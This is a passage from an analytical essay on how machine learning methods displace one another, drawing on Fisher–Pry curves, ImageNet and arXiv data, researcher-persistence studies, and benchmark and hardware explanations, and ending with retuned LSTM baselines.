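where t₀ is the moment when each has half the market and k sets the pace. The fraction f/(1 − f) is the number of people using the new technology for each person still using the old one, and it grows by the same factor every year. Suppose it triples each year. A new method with 10% of a contest's entries then has 25% a year later, followed by 50%, 75% and 90%. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k years, which Fisher and Pry called the takeover time. In this example k is ln 3, or about 1.1, so the takeover time is four years.

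The share f grows by k·f·(1 − f) a year, which is fastest at the halfway point. One explanation is that a technology spreads by imitation, which requires both users to copy and non-users left to persuade. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) credits the economist Edwin Mansfield with such a contagion model in 1961, and describes a large body of evidence that technologies replace one another gradually, along an S-shaped curve.

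*Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) lists 17 replacements that Fisher and Pry studied. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber, 43 for water-based house paint and 10.5 for a new kind of steel furnace. The data followed the curve closely except for rubber, where the Second World War led to a large effort to support the synthetic product.

The curve covers only two competitors, one of which always replaces the other completely. Fisher and Pry predicted that plastic would be halfway to replacing metal in cars in 1981, ten years after they published, yet cars are still mostly metal. A close fit also doesn't show that an old method is obsolete, because the method's share falls to zero on the curve whether people left it because it performed worse or because it went out of fashion.

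### Contest entrants and papers

The ImageNet contest gives one of the clearest counts of machine learning competitors moving to a new method. The table uses the team lists and descriptions in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) is the source for the absence of deep learning in the first two years.

| Year | Teams | Teams using convolutional networks |
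|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 0 |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 |
| 2013 | 24 | "the vast majority" |
| 2014 | 36 | "almost all" |

Only 2012 has a usable number, because the formula doesn't work for a share of zero and the accounts of 2013 and 2014 give no figures. The takeover time was 1.5 years if "the vast majority" means 80%, 1.2 years if it means 90%, and one year if it means 95%.

The 2012 share is even less certain, because one team in six is consistent with an underlying share from 0.4% to 64%. Combined with the 90% share in 2013, that range gives a takeover time of between 0.6 and 2.7 years. A line can be drawn through any two points, so these data show that the takeover was very fast but not whether it followed Fisher and Pry's curve. Translation changed almost as quickly. By Philipp Koehn's account, WMT received one purely neural system in 2015, and almost all its entries were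 neural by 2017.

Most of the teams in the 2013 ImageNet contest were newcomers, so they had not switched from an earlier method there. More teams entered that year than in the previous three years combined, and only four of the 24 came from universities that had competed in 2012 (Amsterdam, Oxford, Tokyo and Toronto). Newcomers can greatly change a method's share of entries even if no established group switches.

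Counting teams as users or non-users also misses those that combined old and new methods. Amsterdam won the 2013 object-detection task with hand-designed colour measurements and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists two versions of another system, from NEC and the University of Missouri, which scored 19.6 out of 100 with hand-designed measurements alone and 20.9 when features from a ready-made network were added.

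The methods in published papers changed more slowly. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify papers on the preprint server arXiv by method, based on their titles and abstracts. Among computer vision papers on relevant topics, hand-designed features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. In language research, recurrent networks fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%.

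Applying the formula to the falling shares gives rough takeover times. The table also includes Zhu and Rzeszotarski's count of the shift in mentions from BERT to GPT models.

| Replacement | Data used | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet teams moving to convolutional networks | One share and one verbal description | About 1 year |
| Mentions moving from BERT to GPT models | Two shares, three years apart | About 5 years |
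| Vision papers leaving hand-designed features | Two shares, nine years apart | About 9 years |
| Language papers leaving recurrent networks | Two shares, six years apart | About 11 years |

The estimates depend on the start date and on which methods are compared. The vision figure drops to seven years if the decline began with AlexNet in 2012. The 11-year figure compares recurrent networks with every other method. If we count only papers that used either a recurrent network or a transformer, the transformer's share went from zero to 87% in six years, which would roughly halve the takeover time.

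Contest entrants probably moved faster because they were competing for the best score, so a large gap between methods left them little reason to keep using the old one. Papers also come from people who use a model as a tool, study its behaviour or are finishing a thesis they began years earlier. Five to eleven years is still quick compared with the replacements on Fisher and Pry's list, several of which took more than 40.

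A method's share of papers can also fall while the number of papers using it stays the same. If a field publishes 200 papers a year and 100 use the old method, its share is 50%. If the field grows to 1,000 papers a year and the same researchers keep publishing their 100, the share falls to 10%, though nobody has abandoned the method. Recurrent networks' share fell by a factor of six between 2016 and 2022, so if the number of language papers grew sixfold over that period, the number about recurrent networks was the same at the end as at the beginning.

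### Word counts and a forecast

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) of MIT Technology Review tried to chart such changes across all of AI by counting the words in every abstract in arXiv's artificial intelligence section up to November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" fell the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose. Hao saw three shifts: from hand-written rules to machine learning by the early 2000s, to neural networks from the early 2010s, and towards reinforcement learning a few years later.

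Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that ideas compete fiercely and then, once in a while, "a switch flips" and everyone converges on one of them. Hao listed a dominant technique for each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end.

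This forecast has done badly so far. In late 2026 the leading systems for language, vision, speech and translation are all deep networks. When Hao's article appeared in January 2019, three months after BERT, transformers were already starting to replace recurrent networks. Someone who counts the transformer as a new technique could say Domingos was right, but that change happened within deep learning and did not end its era.

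The historical pattern was also weaker than the list makes it look. The papers begin in 1993, so the counts don't cover the first three periods. Hao herself describes the data for the 1990s and 2000s as showing "steady competition" between neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods, which is hard to reconcile with one technique dominating each decade. The rise of neural networks after 2012 is therefore the only clear, sudden switch between learning methods in her data.

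Hao also described a sudden turning point in reinforcement learning, writing that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go in October 2015 and that the effect on research was immediate. But AlphaGo's opponent that month was the European champion, Fan Hui, and DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that March. A difference of a few months is minor on a chart of 25 years, but it is important for the claim that researchers responded at once.

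Hao warned that her collection held only a fraction of each year's work. Single words are also ambiguous, since "network" can mean a Bayesian or social network as well as a neural one. In *Topic Space Trajectories*, Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2020) avoided choosing words in advance by having an algorithm sort about 61,000 machine learning abstracts into topics based on which words appeared together. Two of the 22 topics had "neural" among their top words. One was about artificial networks and the other about neurons, spikes and synapses, so counting uses of "neural" would have combined them.

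### Why citations, keywords and stated beliefs give different dates

Citations are a common way to look for a change of direction in science, but they accumulate slowly. The disruption index asks whether later papers cite a new paper instead of the work it built on:

D = (N − B) / (N + B + O)

N is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both it and its sources, and O the number that cite only the sources. The index, D, runs from −1 to 1. If 60 papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the sources, D is 0.4. Heavily cited sources can pull D toward zero. If 1,980 papers cite only the sources instead of 20, D falls to about 0.02.

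Researchers usually wait five years before calculating the index, so they could not have calculated it for the transformer paper of June 2017 until mid-2022. Waiting wouldn't have helped much, because Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that three versions of the index stayed near zero throughout the move to transformers. BERT scored −0.06, perhaps because people who cite it often cite the transformer paper too. The transformer paper had no usable score because the citation database had split its record.

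Keywords can be counted as soon as a paper appears, but only by someone who knows which ones to count. Nobody could have tracked "transformer" in 2015, because it wasn't yet the name of a network. Even after it was, the word appeared in only about a quarter of the abstracts whose methods didn't use recurrence. Counting "attention" would have picked up papers that still relied on LSTMs, because researchers were adding attention to them before 2017.

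Ustyuzhanin and colleagues therefore looked at what researchers took for granted. They used a language model to classify each abstract by whether the researchers assumed the established approach, argued against it or reported its limitations. They recorded a shift when the share of abstracts in one of these categories rose more than two standard deviations above its early average for two quarters in a row. On a sample of about 100 language abstracts, excluding off-topic papers, the models' majority verdict on whether a paper relied on recurrence matched the human verdict 88% of the time.

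| | Vision: hand-designed features to convolutional networks | Language: recurrent networks to transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark result | Late 2012 | Mid-2017 |
| First signal in the abstracts | Early 2013 | Early 2016 |
| Earliest possible five-year citation index | Late 2017 | Mid-2022 |

The signal appears about five years before the citation index registers the change in vision and six years before in language, but most of that lead comes from the index's waiting period. In vision, the signal came one quarter after AlexNet and consisted of papers arguing against hand-designed features, as one would expect in a real replacement.

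In language, the signal came five quarters before the transformer paper, but it was a rise in the share of papers that assumed recurrent networks, from about 20% to 61%. It appeared because the old method was at the height of its popularity, and it would have appeared even if LSTMs had stayed dominant for another ten years. Papers arguing against recurrence, or reporting its limitations, never reached the threshold. The study shows that abstracts can reveal a change of method much sooner than citations do, but not that they gave warning of transformers.

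There are only two cases, both chosen because their outcomes were already well known, so it is too early to say how often such a signal would give a false alarm.

### The rush and the search for faults

We also learn little from paper counts about what people do with a new method. Gururaja and colleagues asked language researchers about this in interviews of about an hour each. They chose people from different career stages and research areas, and asked them to suggest others. About two thirds worked in universities and the rest in industry. The team labelled recurring themes in the transcripts, and a member who had not attended the interview applied the final labels to each transcript.

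The team call the rush to apply a new method everywhere the "exploit" phase. One interviewee called it a land grab, and another remembered the years after AlexNet, when every other vision paper seemed to apply an ImageNet-trained network to some new dataset. Many regarded such work as easy and rather low in status, but it attracted citations. One researcher joked that sorting their publications by citation count would identify their own exploit work. It was also a safe choice early in a career.

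The rush ends when another success no longer surprises anyone. In the "explore" phase that follows, more people study the method's biases, how much data and computation it needs, and how it works inside, and some try to design a replacement. The interviewees disagreed about which phase recent work belonged to. Some saw training ever larger models as a reliable recipe and therefore exploitation, while a minority thought that larger models were producing real surprises.

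The rush to a new method is also useful. Interviewees said that it shows where the method works, and that the obvious ideas that fail point to new problems.

A Fisher–Pry curve can't distinguish the two phases, because a paper that applies BERT to restaurant reviews and a paper that exposes BERT's biases both add to BERT's share. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research, cited BERT, though Gururaja and colleagues note that not every paper citing BERT uses it. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year: the transformer paper, with 27% in 2021, and GloVe, a set of word vectors, with 21% in 2019. Shared software made it easier for everyone to start from the same few models.

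The sample probably over-represents people who coped well with earlier changes. Everyone interviewed had published at least three papers in the field, most worked at Western institutions, and all the academics came from universities with a large research output. People who left when their method went out of fashion would have been hard to find this way.

### What happened to established researchers

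*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) examines how the change affected careers. It follows 5,359 researchers who published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences of the time, and tracks their papers at those conferences until 2022.

Their measure of persistence compares the titles and abstracts of a researcher's papers from one year with those from earlier years. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity between old and new work is scored from 0 to 100. Because researchers usually have more old papers than new ones, the calculation draws equal numbers of each 1,000 times and averages the results. The typical score was about 41.

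Persistence here means staying close to one's own earlier work, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a researcher gave up an obsolete method. Somebody who applied a deep network to an old problem would count as having moved, and a researcher could count as highly persistent after working on deep networks since 2006. Researchers whose work was already close to deep learning published more after 2013 and may have been slightly more persistent, presumably because they had less need to change.

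Bao and colleagues mainly compared different years in the same researcher's career, controlling for general year-to-year changes, the researcher's previous results, and the number and standing of co-authors. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among papers from the same conference and year.

- More persistent years were more productive, both before and after 2013. After 2013, ten extra points of persistence went with about 0.28 more papers a year.
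- Before 2013, persistence had no clear link with citation rank. Afterwards the link was more negative by between 0.16 and 0.20 percentile points for each point of persistence, depending on the controls. In the version with all the controls, ten extra points went with a fall of about 1.8 places out of 100.

The average penalty was small. With ten extra points of persistence, a researcher who would otherwise have ranked 50th out of 100 would rank about 52nd. The link between persistence and citations was near zero from 2013 to 2015, then became steadily more negative. By 2022, ten extra points were associated with ranking 2.8 places lower. ImageNet entrants changed methods within about a year, but the penalty for established researchers who stayed with their earlier work built up over most of a decade.

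Researchers who had published the most in the previous year adapted least. Each additional paper was associated with about three more points of persistence the next year. Larger teams, and teams whose members had often worked together, also stayed closer to their earlier work. Past citation success had a much weaker effect. The most prolific researchers had the most output to lose by retraining, so their persistence was not necessarily stubbornness.

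Researchers who stopped publishing at the conferences could bias the study's results. In the group, 1,398 researchers published there in 2012 and 588 in 2015. Some of this drop would have happened without deep learning, because the group consists of people who had already published by 2012, and many students publish once or twice before leaving research. Those who left tended to be junior, with fewer papers and citations. Researchers' earlier persistence did not predict whether they left, and adding back those who had left, under a neutral assumption, made the penalty slightly larger.

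It is harder to establish that persistence caused the loss of citations. A researcher who stays with a declining subject will have fewer readers, however good the work is. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic reduced the loss by about a fifth. Separately, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar careers before 2013. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year afterwards than their matches, but the difference in citation rank was about one place and could easily have been due to chance.

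The conferences' topics also moved steadily closer to those of ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. Bao and colleagues can't separate a difference in quality from a change in what reviewers and readers wanted. The penalty is therefore evidence that older lines of work lost attention, but only weak evidence that their methods had lost their value.

Most researchers moved only partway. After 2012, about 60% of the yearly persistence scores fell between 25 and 50. Citation rank was highest for researchers who moved furthest and output was highest for those who moved least, so neither measure of individual success peaked in that range. Researchers who cared about both could reasonably keep part of their old research going, though many may also have found further change too expensive or too risky.

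## Why work on older methods dries up

The small citation penalty for staying with earlier work does not explain why research on the older methods dried up. The four main explanations are that the older method loses on merit, the newer method's success changes how people judge methods, a single measure of success narrows the field, or the available chips and software favour one method over another. More than one can be true, but they predict different results if somebody took up a neglected method again.

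### Losing on merit

The simplest explanation is that researchers switch to a new method when a fair comparison shows it is ahead, because they expect another year of work on it to achieve more. This can be a sensible choice even while the old method is still better for some tasks. Researchers care about how much a method can still improve, while people who need a working system care about how well it performs today, so a method can stay in use long after researchers stop working on it.

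AlexNet's large lead in 2012 and the steeper scaling curves of transformers both fit this explanation. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) recounts a 2017 argument about deep learning. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award for their earlier work on support vector machines, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood well why it worked. Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks, defended choosing methods by results. He compared people who keep to methods with a good theory, and ignore ones that work better, to someone searching for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

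Merit doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because researchers didn't respond to earlier large wins as they did to ImageNet. Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but that these wins affected the field far less than AlexNet's ImageNet win at the end of that September. Those contests had narrower subjects, such as traffic signs and Chinese handwriting, so ImageNet was arguably a better guide to what networks could do in general. But this argument assumes that a huge and varied dataset is the right place to compare methods, and not everyone in the field thought so at the time.

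### Success that changes the standard

Dotan and Milli use "model-type" to mean a family of methods that extract patterns from data in a similar way, such as neural networks, decision trees or support vector machines. Researchers commit to a model-type when a striking success convinces them that it will work on many other problems. They then look for tasks it does badly and try to improve it there, as they did with deep learning on logical reasoning. When it fails, they change its settings before they consider a different method. They also collect the data, buy the processors and write the software it needs, which gives that model-type an advantage in the next comparison.

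This resembles two accounts of how science develops. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time working within a paradigm, which in the narrowest sense is an accepted solution that they use as a pattern for solving other problems. They extend its scope and make it more precise, much as language researchers applied BERT to one task after another. Imre Lakatos described research programmes, which have a core of hypotheses that scientists defend and a surrounding layer of assumptions they are willing to change. When a prediction from Newton's laws fails, an astronomer suspects the telescope or the estimated mass of a planet before suspecting the laws. A deep learning researcher whose network fails likewise suspects the settings, or asks for more data and computation.

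The comparison is imperfect because a type of model isn't a theory. A support vector machine, unlike Newton's laws, isn't a description of the world that could turn out to be wrong. Researchers can only judge how well it does a job, and they may disagree about which job matters.

Kuhn thought that rival paradigms were "incommensurable", meaning that scientists have no fully neutral standard for comparing them. His reasons were that important words change their meaning from one paradigm to the next, that scientists on each side see different things in the same observations, and that they disagree about which problems are important and what counts as solving them. Philosophers have mostly attacked the argument about words. Dotan and Milli don't need it, because disagreement about problems and standards is enough for their case. In the invented birdsong example, the ranger with 60 recordings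 and the researchers with 50,000 would choose different methods without either making a mistake.

Their main evidence is how researchers' assumptions changed after 2012. When Jia Deng and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object before handling one of them well. ImageNet's first contest was a side event at the better-established PASCAL VOC, which had 19,737 images in 20 categories that year, while ImageNet had more than a million in 1,000. After AlexNet, many researchers came to see large datasets as the obvious way forward. OpenAI found that the computation used in leading training runs doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

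Neural networks gain more than most methods from extra data and computation. Dotan and Milli conclude that ImageNet shows that deep learning is better only if one already accepts that methods should be compared with plenty of both. They add that this standard has social drawbacks, because it favours organisations that can afford the equipment and gives little weight to privacy or energy use.

The order of events supports only part of this argument. ImageNet's organisers chose a large dataset before any neural network had entered, so deep learning's success can't have caused that choice. More likely, the organisers changed the test, a network won it, and that win led the rest of the field to adopt the test's assumptions. Deep learning also did well on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark. By 2014, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley had improved the benchmark's best object-detection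 score by more than 30% with a convolutional network. However, they had first trained the network on ImageNet, so this result also depended on a large dataset.

If Dotan and Milli are right, older methods should rank higher when people score them with little data, on cheap computers, or on how well a person can follow their decisions. Such comparisons should also have become less common as deep learning rose. Koch and Peterson report a change of this kind, in which tables that give only accuracy have largely replaced learning curves in machine learning papers. Learning curves plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so they show which method does best with few.

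### One measure of success

Koch and Peterson put more weight on the scoring system itself. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, searched archives, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

Their history begins in the 1960s, when the American military research agency DARPA started giving a few leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Rival schools of AI each pursued a separate idea of intelligence and tested it on toy problems, but they had no agreed way to settle arguments. Funding collapsed in the 1980s when the results fell short of the promises.

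In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a speech recognition contest. Teams would run their programs on recordings they hadn't seen, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The hidden Markov model won narrowly, then decisively the following year, when five more teams took part. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but now they had to explain why their own systems made more mistakes. Similar contests spread to translation, search and vision, and a record score gradually became a normal condition for publishing at the best venues.

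A single measure can narrow a field by influencing what individual researchers choose to work on. Suppose a neural network holds the record on a benchmark with 90%, while the best support vector machine gets 84%. A student who raises the network's score by 0.3 points has a new record and probably a paper. Another student raises the support vector machine's score by four points, but 88% is still below the record, and reviewers may see no reason to publish the result. Koch and Peterson argue that the safest career choice is therefore to start from the current leader and improve it slightly.

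Some language researchers described similar pressure in interviews with Gururaja and colleagues. One said that people who try to break with the current paradigm get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". A more common complaint was that the field had grown so fast that most reviewers were now junior and had little experience of earlier work.

To measure the narrowing, Koch and Peterson searched their papers for keywords from five approaches and estimated how quickly new papers appeared on each. Deep learning surged in 2013, while research on the others remained "stagnant". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission Joint Research Centre review of about 100 studies, cites this work for the claim that boosting (which combines many weak predictors), Bayesian networks, Bayesian non-parametric models and support vector machines faded around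 2014.

"Fading" here means a falling share of a growing field. Koch and Peterson say in a note that they count a constant number of papers as a decline, so the question is why the older methods got almost none of the growth. Newcomers have no old skills to protect and choose a method mainly by what teachers, reviewers and employers seem to want.

The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Benchmarks dominated much of the field for more than 20 years before 2012, yet in that period researchers worked on decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, each of which was popular for some years. Koch and Peterson give two reasons for this variety. Mathematical theory and peer review still rewarded other qualities, such as simplicity and learning from little data, and the main methods were about equally accurate with the computers and datasets of the time.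 A single measure seems to narrow a field only once one method clearly outperforms the others on it, so the explanation depends partly on merit, at least as the benchmark defines it.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the work, describes benchmarking and deep learning as supporting each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. Because the networks are hard to understand, they are harder to judge in other ways, so people rely on benchmarks even more.

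Corporate funding then reinforced the pattern. Koch and Peterson put American government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, compared with at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta. A company can be fairly confident that a larger network will score better, while a search for a new kind of method may produce nothing. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than other organisations. Across AI papers on arXiv, the variety of topics grew while deep learning was spreading to new uses, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. The datasets used to test methods also come from a small number of institutions. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who had studied about 400 institutions said that about 12 had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

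Measures of variety based on the wording of papers can be misleading. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found an apparent loss of variety in the health and life sciences after 2022, but much of it disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. The papers' formats had converged more than their subjects had.

If researchers abandon older methods because their field judges work by a single score, such fields should narrow to fewer methods faster than fields that weigh several qualities. A method slightly behind the leader should also attract almost as little work as one far behind, because neither can produce a record score.

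### The right chips and libraries

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available computers and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is the neural network, which was poorly suited to them for decades before it succeeded.

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so running 100 images through it takes 100 million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough simple processors could do them all at once. The central processors (CPUs) in ordinary computers are designed for many different kinds of work and can handle only a few such operations at a time. Graphics processors (GPUs) do large numbers of identical calculations in parallel, because video games require it. A decision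 tree gains less from parallel processing because it tests one condition at a time, and each result determines which condition it tests next.

Researchers had the main parts of a deep convolutional network by 1989, but they had no affordable machine that could train a large one. Custom chips for neural networks existed in the late 1980s and 1990s, but demand was too low to cover the cost of developing them. Games then created a mass market for GPUs, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in design to LeCun's 1989 network, but with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. This slightly overstates the similarity, because AlexNet also used a simpler function inside each unit, which many people consider essential to the revival. Still, most of the difference was size, which GPUs made possible.

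Hooker illustrates the gain from GPUs with a 2012 Google experiment, in which a network needed 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats. She writes that another team did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. That team, Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford, used three machines with four GPUs each, so Hooker's figure seems to describe only one machine. A university laboratory could still obtain 12 GPUs, but not 16,000 CPU cores.

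Hooker worries that the same thing is now happening to other ideas. A new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for calculations they expect to stay in demand, which are the ones neural networks already use. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes how software adds to the problem. Engineers write highly tuned routines for a few standard operations, and a researcher who needs a different operation has to build it from routines poorly suited to it.

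Barham and Isard ran into this with capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They found that the unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs, but efficient versions for GPUs and Google's own AI chips were very hard to write. Nearly all machine learning research uses such chips, so an idea that runs slowly on them is tested in fewer and smaller experiments and produces weaker results, which discourage anyone from writing faster software for it. Capsule networks may be a worse design, but we can't tell from their poor results on these chips.

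More recent versions of this worry concern the transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips tuned for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word.

Language researchers described a similar "software lottery" to Gururaja and colleagues. Some remembered spending most of their time rewriting other people's programs from scratch. Shared libraries such as PyTorch ended much of that work, and the time a new student needed to get started fell from about six months to a few weeks. But the libraries mainly helped people using the methods they supported. One researcher said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do." Gururaja and colleagues compare a popular library to a research grant, because it lets a group do work it otherwise couldn't. Researchers whose ideas don't fit the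 library have to compete without that help.

Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to rules and logic. Hooker thinks this helps explain why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and most people who wanted one had to use lower-level languages such as C++.

The 2023 blog post *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* argues that successful methods adapt basic principles of intelligence, shared by brains and machines, to whatever hardware can run them. On this view, hardware doesn't arbitrarily determine which methods succeed. The post's evidence is that almost all machine learning research before 2012 used CPUs, yet the field abandoned them for GPUs. This shows that a strong enough method can get researchers to switch hardware, but the switch took more than 20 years and happened only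 after gamers had paid for the chips.

The appeal to shared principles is weaker. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, list many ways in which artificial networks differ from brains, and note that transformers came from work on translation, with no biological inspiration. Two of their examples help in judging the hardware lottery. Spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, have attracted few machine learning researchers since the 1990s, largely because they run poorly on standard chips. Real neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs together. Imitating this would often take one changed line of code, but it hasn't caught on either. Bad tools can keep researchers from testing an idea properly, but many ideas that are easy to test also fail to catch on.

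Researchers can influence their tools as well as adapt to them. Saphra and colleagues recommend writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. They draw on Kuhn's point that the dominant paradigm shapes how new tools develop, so people who work outside it will probably have to do more to influence the tools themselves.

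### Benchmarks as a way back in

Any case against benchmarks has to account for the two unpopular methods they brought back. Hidden Markov models won DARPA's contest while linguists looked down on them. Mainstream vision researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, as LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton put it, until one of them won ImageNet. Neither team had to convince reviewers that its approach was elegant or promising, because anyone could compare the scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the ImageNet contest "a striking showcase" for deep learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the main ethical objections to benchmarks, including that they favour large companies, but still considers it undeniable that they have driven progress.

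The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed disagreed sharply about the effect of benchmarks. Some thought that funders obsessed with scores had denied money to ideas that didn't work immediately, including neural networks before 2011. Others said that measurement had finally rid the field of techniques people liked for their elegance even though they performed badly. Both groups could be right about neural networks, since low benchmark scores gave people a reason to ignore them until their scores became too good to dismiss.

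However, a benchmark can revive interest in a method only if the method does well at what the benchmark measures. A test of accuracy with a million examples doesn't reward a method for learning from 60, or for making decisions a doctor can check. Competing on benchmarks has also become more expensive. The AlexNet team trained its network in under a week on two graphics cards meant for games. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that nobody can now build a separate system to compete on the major benchmarks, and that everyone has to start from the existing infrastructure. Repeating the success neural networks had in 2012 would be much harder for an unpopular method that needs new software and a large training run.

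### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to give a neglected method as much effort as its rival. If it still loses at every realistic budget, its weaker performance is probably enough to explain the neglect. If it catches up, researchers abandoned it for some other reason, or at least too early. Fishman and Hancox-Li think only similar investment could settle the question. They cite metric learning (teaching a program which items are similar), where a decade of apparent progress mostly disappeared once researchers accounted for the growth in computation.

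It is hard to put equal effort into an old method and the leading one. A team can match the data, the computing budget and the number of settings it tries, but it can't easily reproduce the ten years of shared software and practical knowledge behind the leading method. Fishman and Hancox-Li call this a switching cost, and it rises with every further year of work on the leading method. If an old method catches up after a few months of tuning, that is strong evidence that people had neglected it unfairly. Failure to catch up is weaker evidence against the method, because it may only have needed more work than one team could give it.

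Researchers could check Dotan and Milli's explanation by keeping the methods the same and changing the test. They could score old and new methods with a tenth or a hundredth of the usual data, under a fixed energy budget, or on a task where a person has to check the reasoning. If the ranking stays the same in every test, the choice of standard made little difference. If it changes, the standard mattered, and someone still has to argue for one standard over another.

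Researchers may abandon older methods because their field judges work by a single measure. The best evidence for this would come from comparing fields that use the same chips and libraries but judge work differently. ImageNet contestants switched methods quickly, while BERT kept a steady share in papers that mentioned language models only in passing. Both fit this explanation. But people who aren't trying to set a record may also need less accuracy, in which case the older model was a reasonable choice for their work.

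New tools offer a natural experiment. When somebody releases a fast routine for an operation that used to run slowly, a method that relies on it becomes faster but is otherwise unchanged. If papers on that method multiply over the next year or two and its scores rise, slow software had been holding it back. If hardly anyone uses the routine, or many people try it and the scores don't improve, slow software was not the main problem.

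## Older methods that caught up after retuning or were built into newer ones

Several teams have run the most direct of these tests, in which they tune an older method as carefully as its newer rival. The older method is then called a retuned baseline.

### How unequal tuning produces a winner

A neural network has settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate and the share of units that dropout switches off. Researchers choose them by trying many combinations and keeping the best, so one method can score higher than another just because researchers tried more combinations for it.

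Suppose two methods are equally good. With randomly chosen settings, each gets 80% right on average, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. Somebody who tries five combinations of settings for the old method can expect a best score of about 82.3%. Somebody who tries 100 for the new one can expect about 85.0%. The new method then seems 2.7 points better, which is enough for a record on many benchmarks.

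People who propose a method usually work on it for months and may train it for longer or on more data than its rivals, whose scores they often copy from earlier papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain of papers that attribute gains from tuning to a new design, and suspect that reviewers encourage this by valuing technical novelty. In principle, a field could set new records, publish many papers and replace an old method with one that is no better.

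### The LSTM against its successors

Lipton and Steinhardt's example is *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), which compared the LSTM, then 20 years old, with two newer recurrent networks that had better published scores. These were the recurrent highway network, which can take several processing steps for each word, and NAS, a design found by an automated search. Melis and colleagues gave all three networks the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose the settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

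The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 60 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Network | Best earlier result | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
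| NAS | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Its lead over NAS was small but real, since Melis and colleagues judged a one-point difference to be reliable. On a second collection, WikiText-2, it led NAS by almost four points. On a third, Enwik8, the LSTM and the highway network tied, slightly behind the published record. Melis and colleagues had trained them for only about a tenth as long as the record holder, so this time the comparison unfairly favored the newer method.

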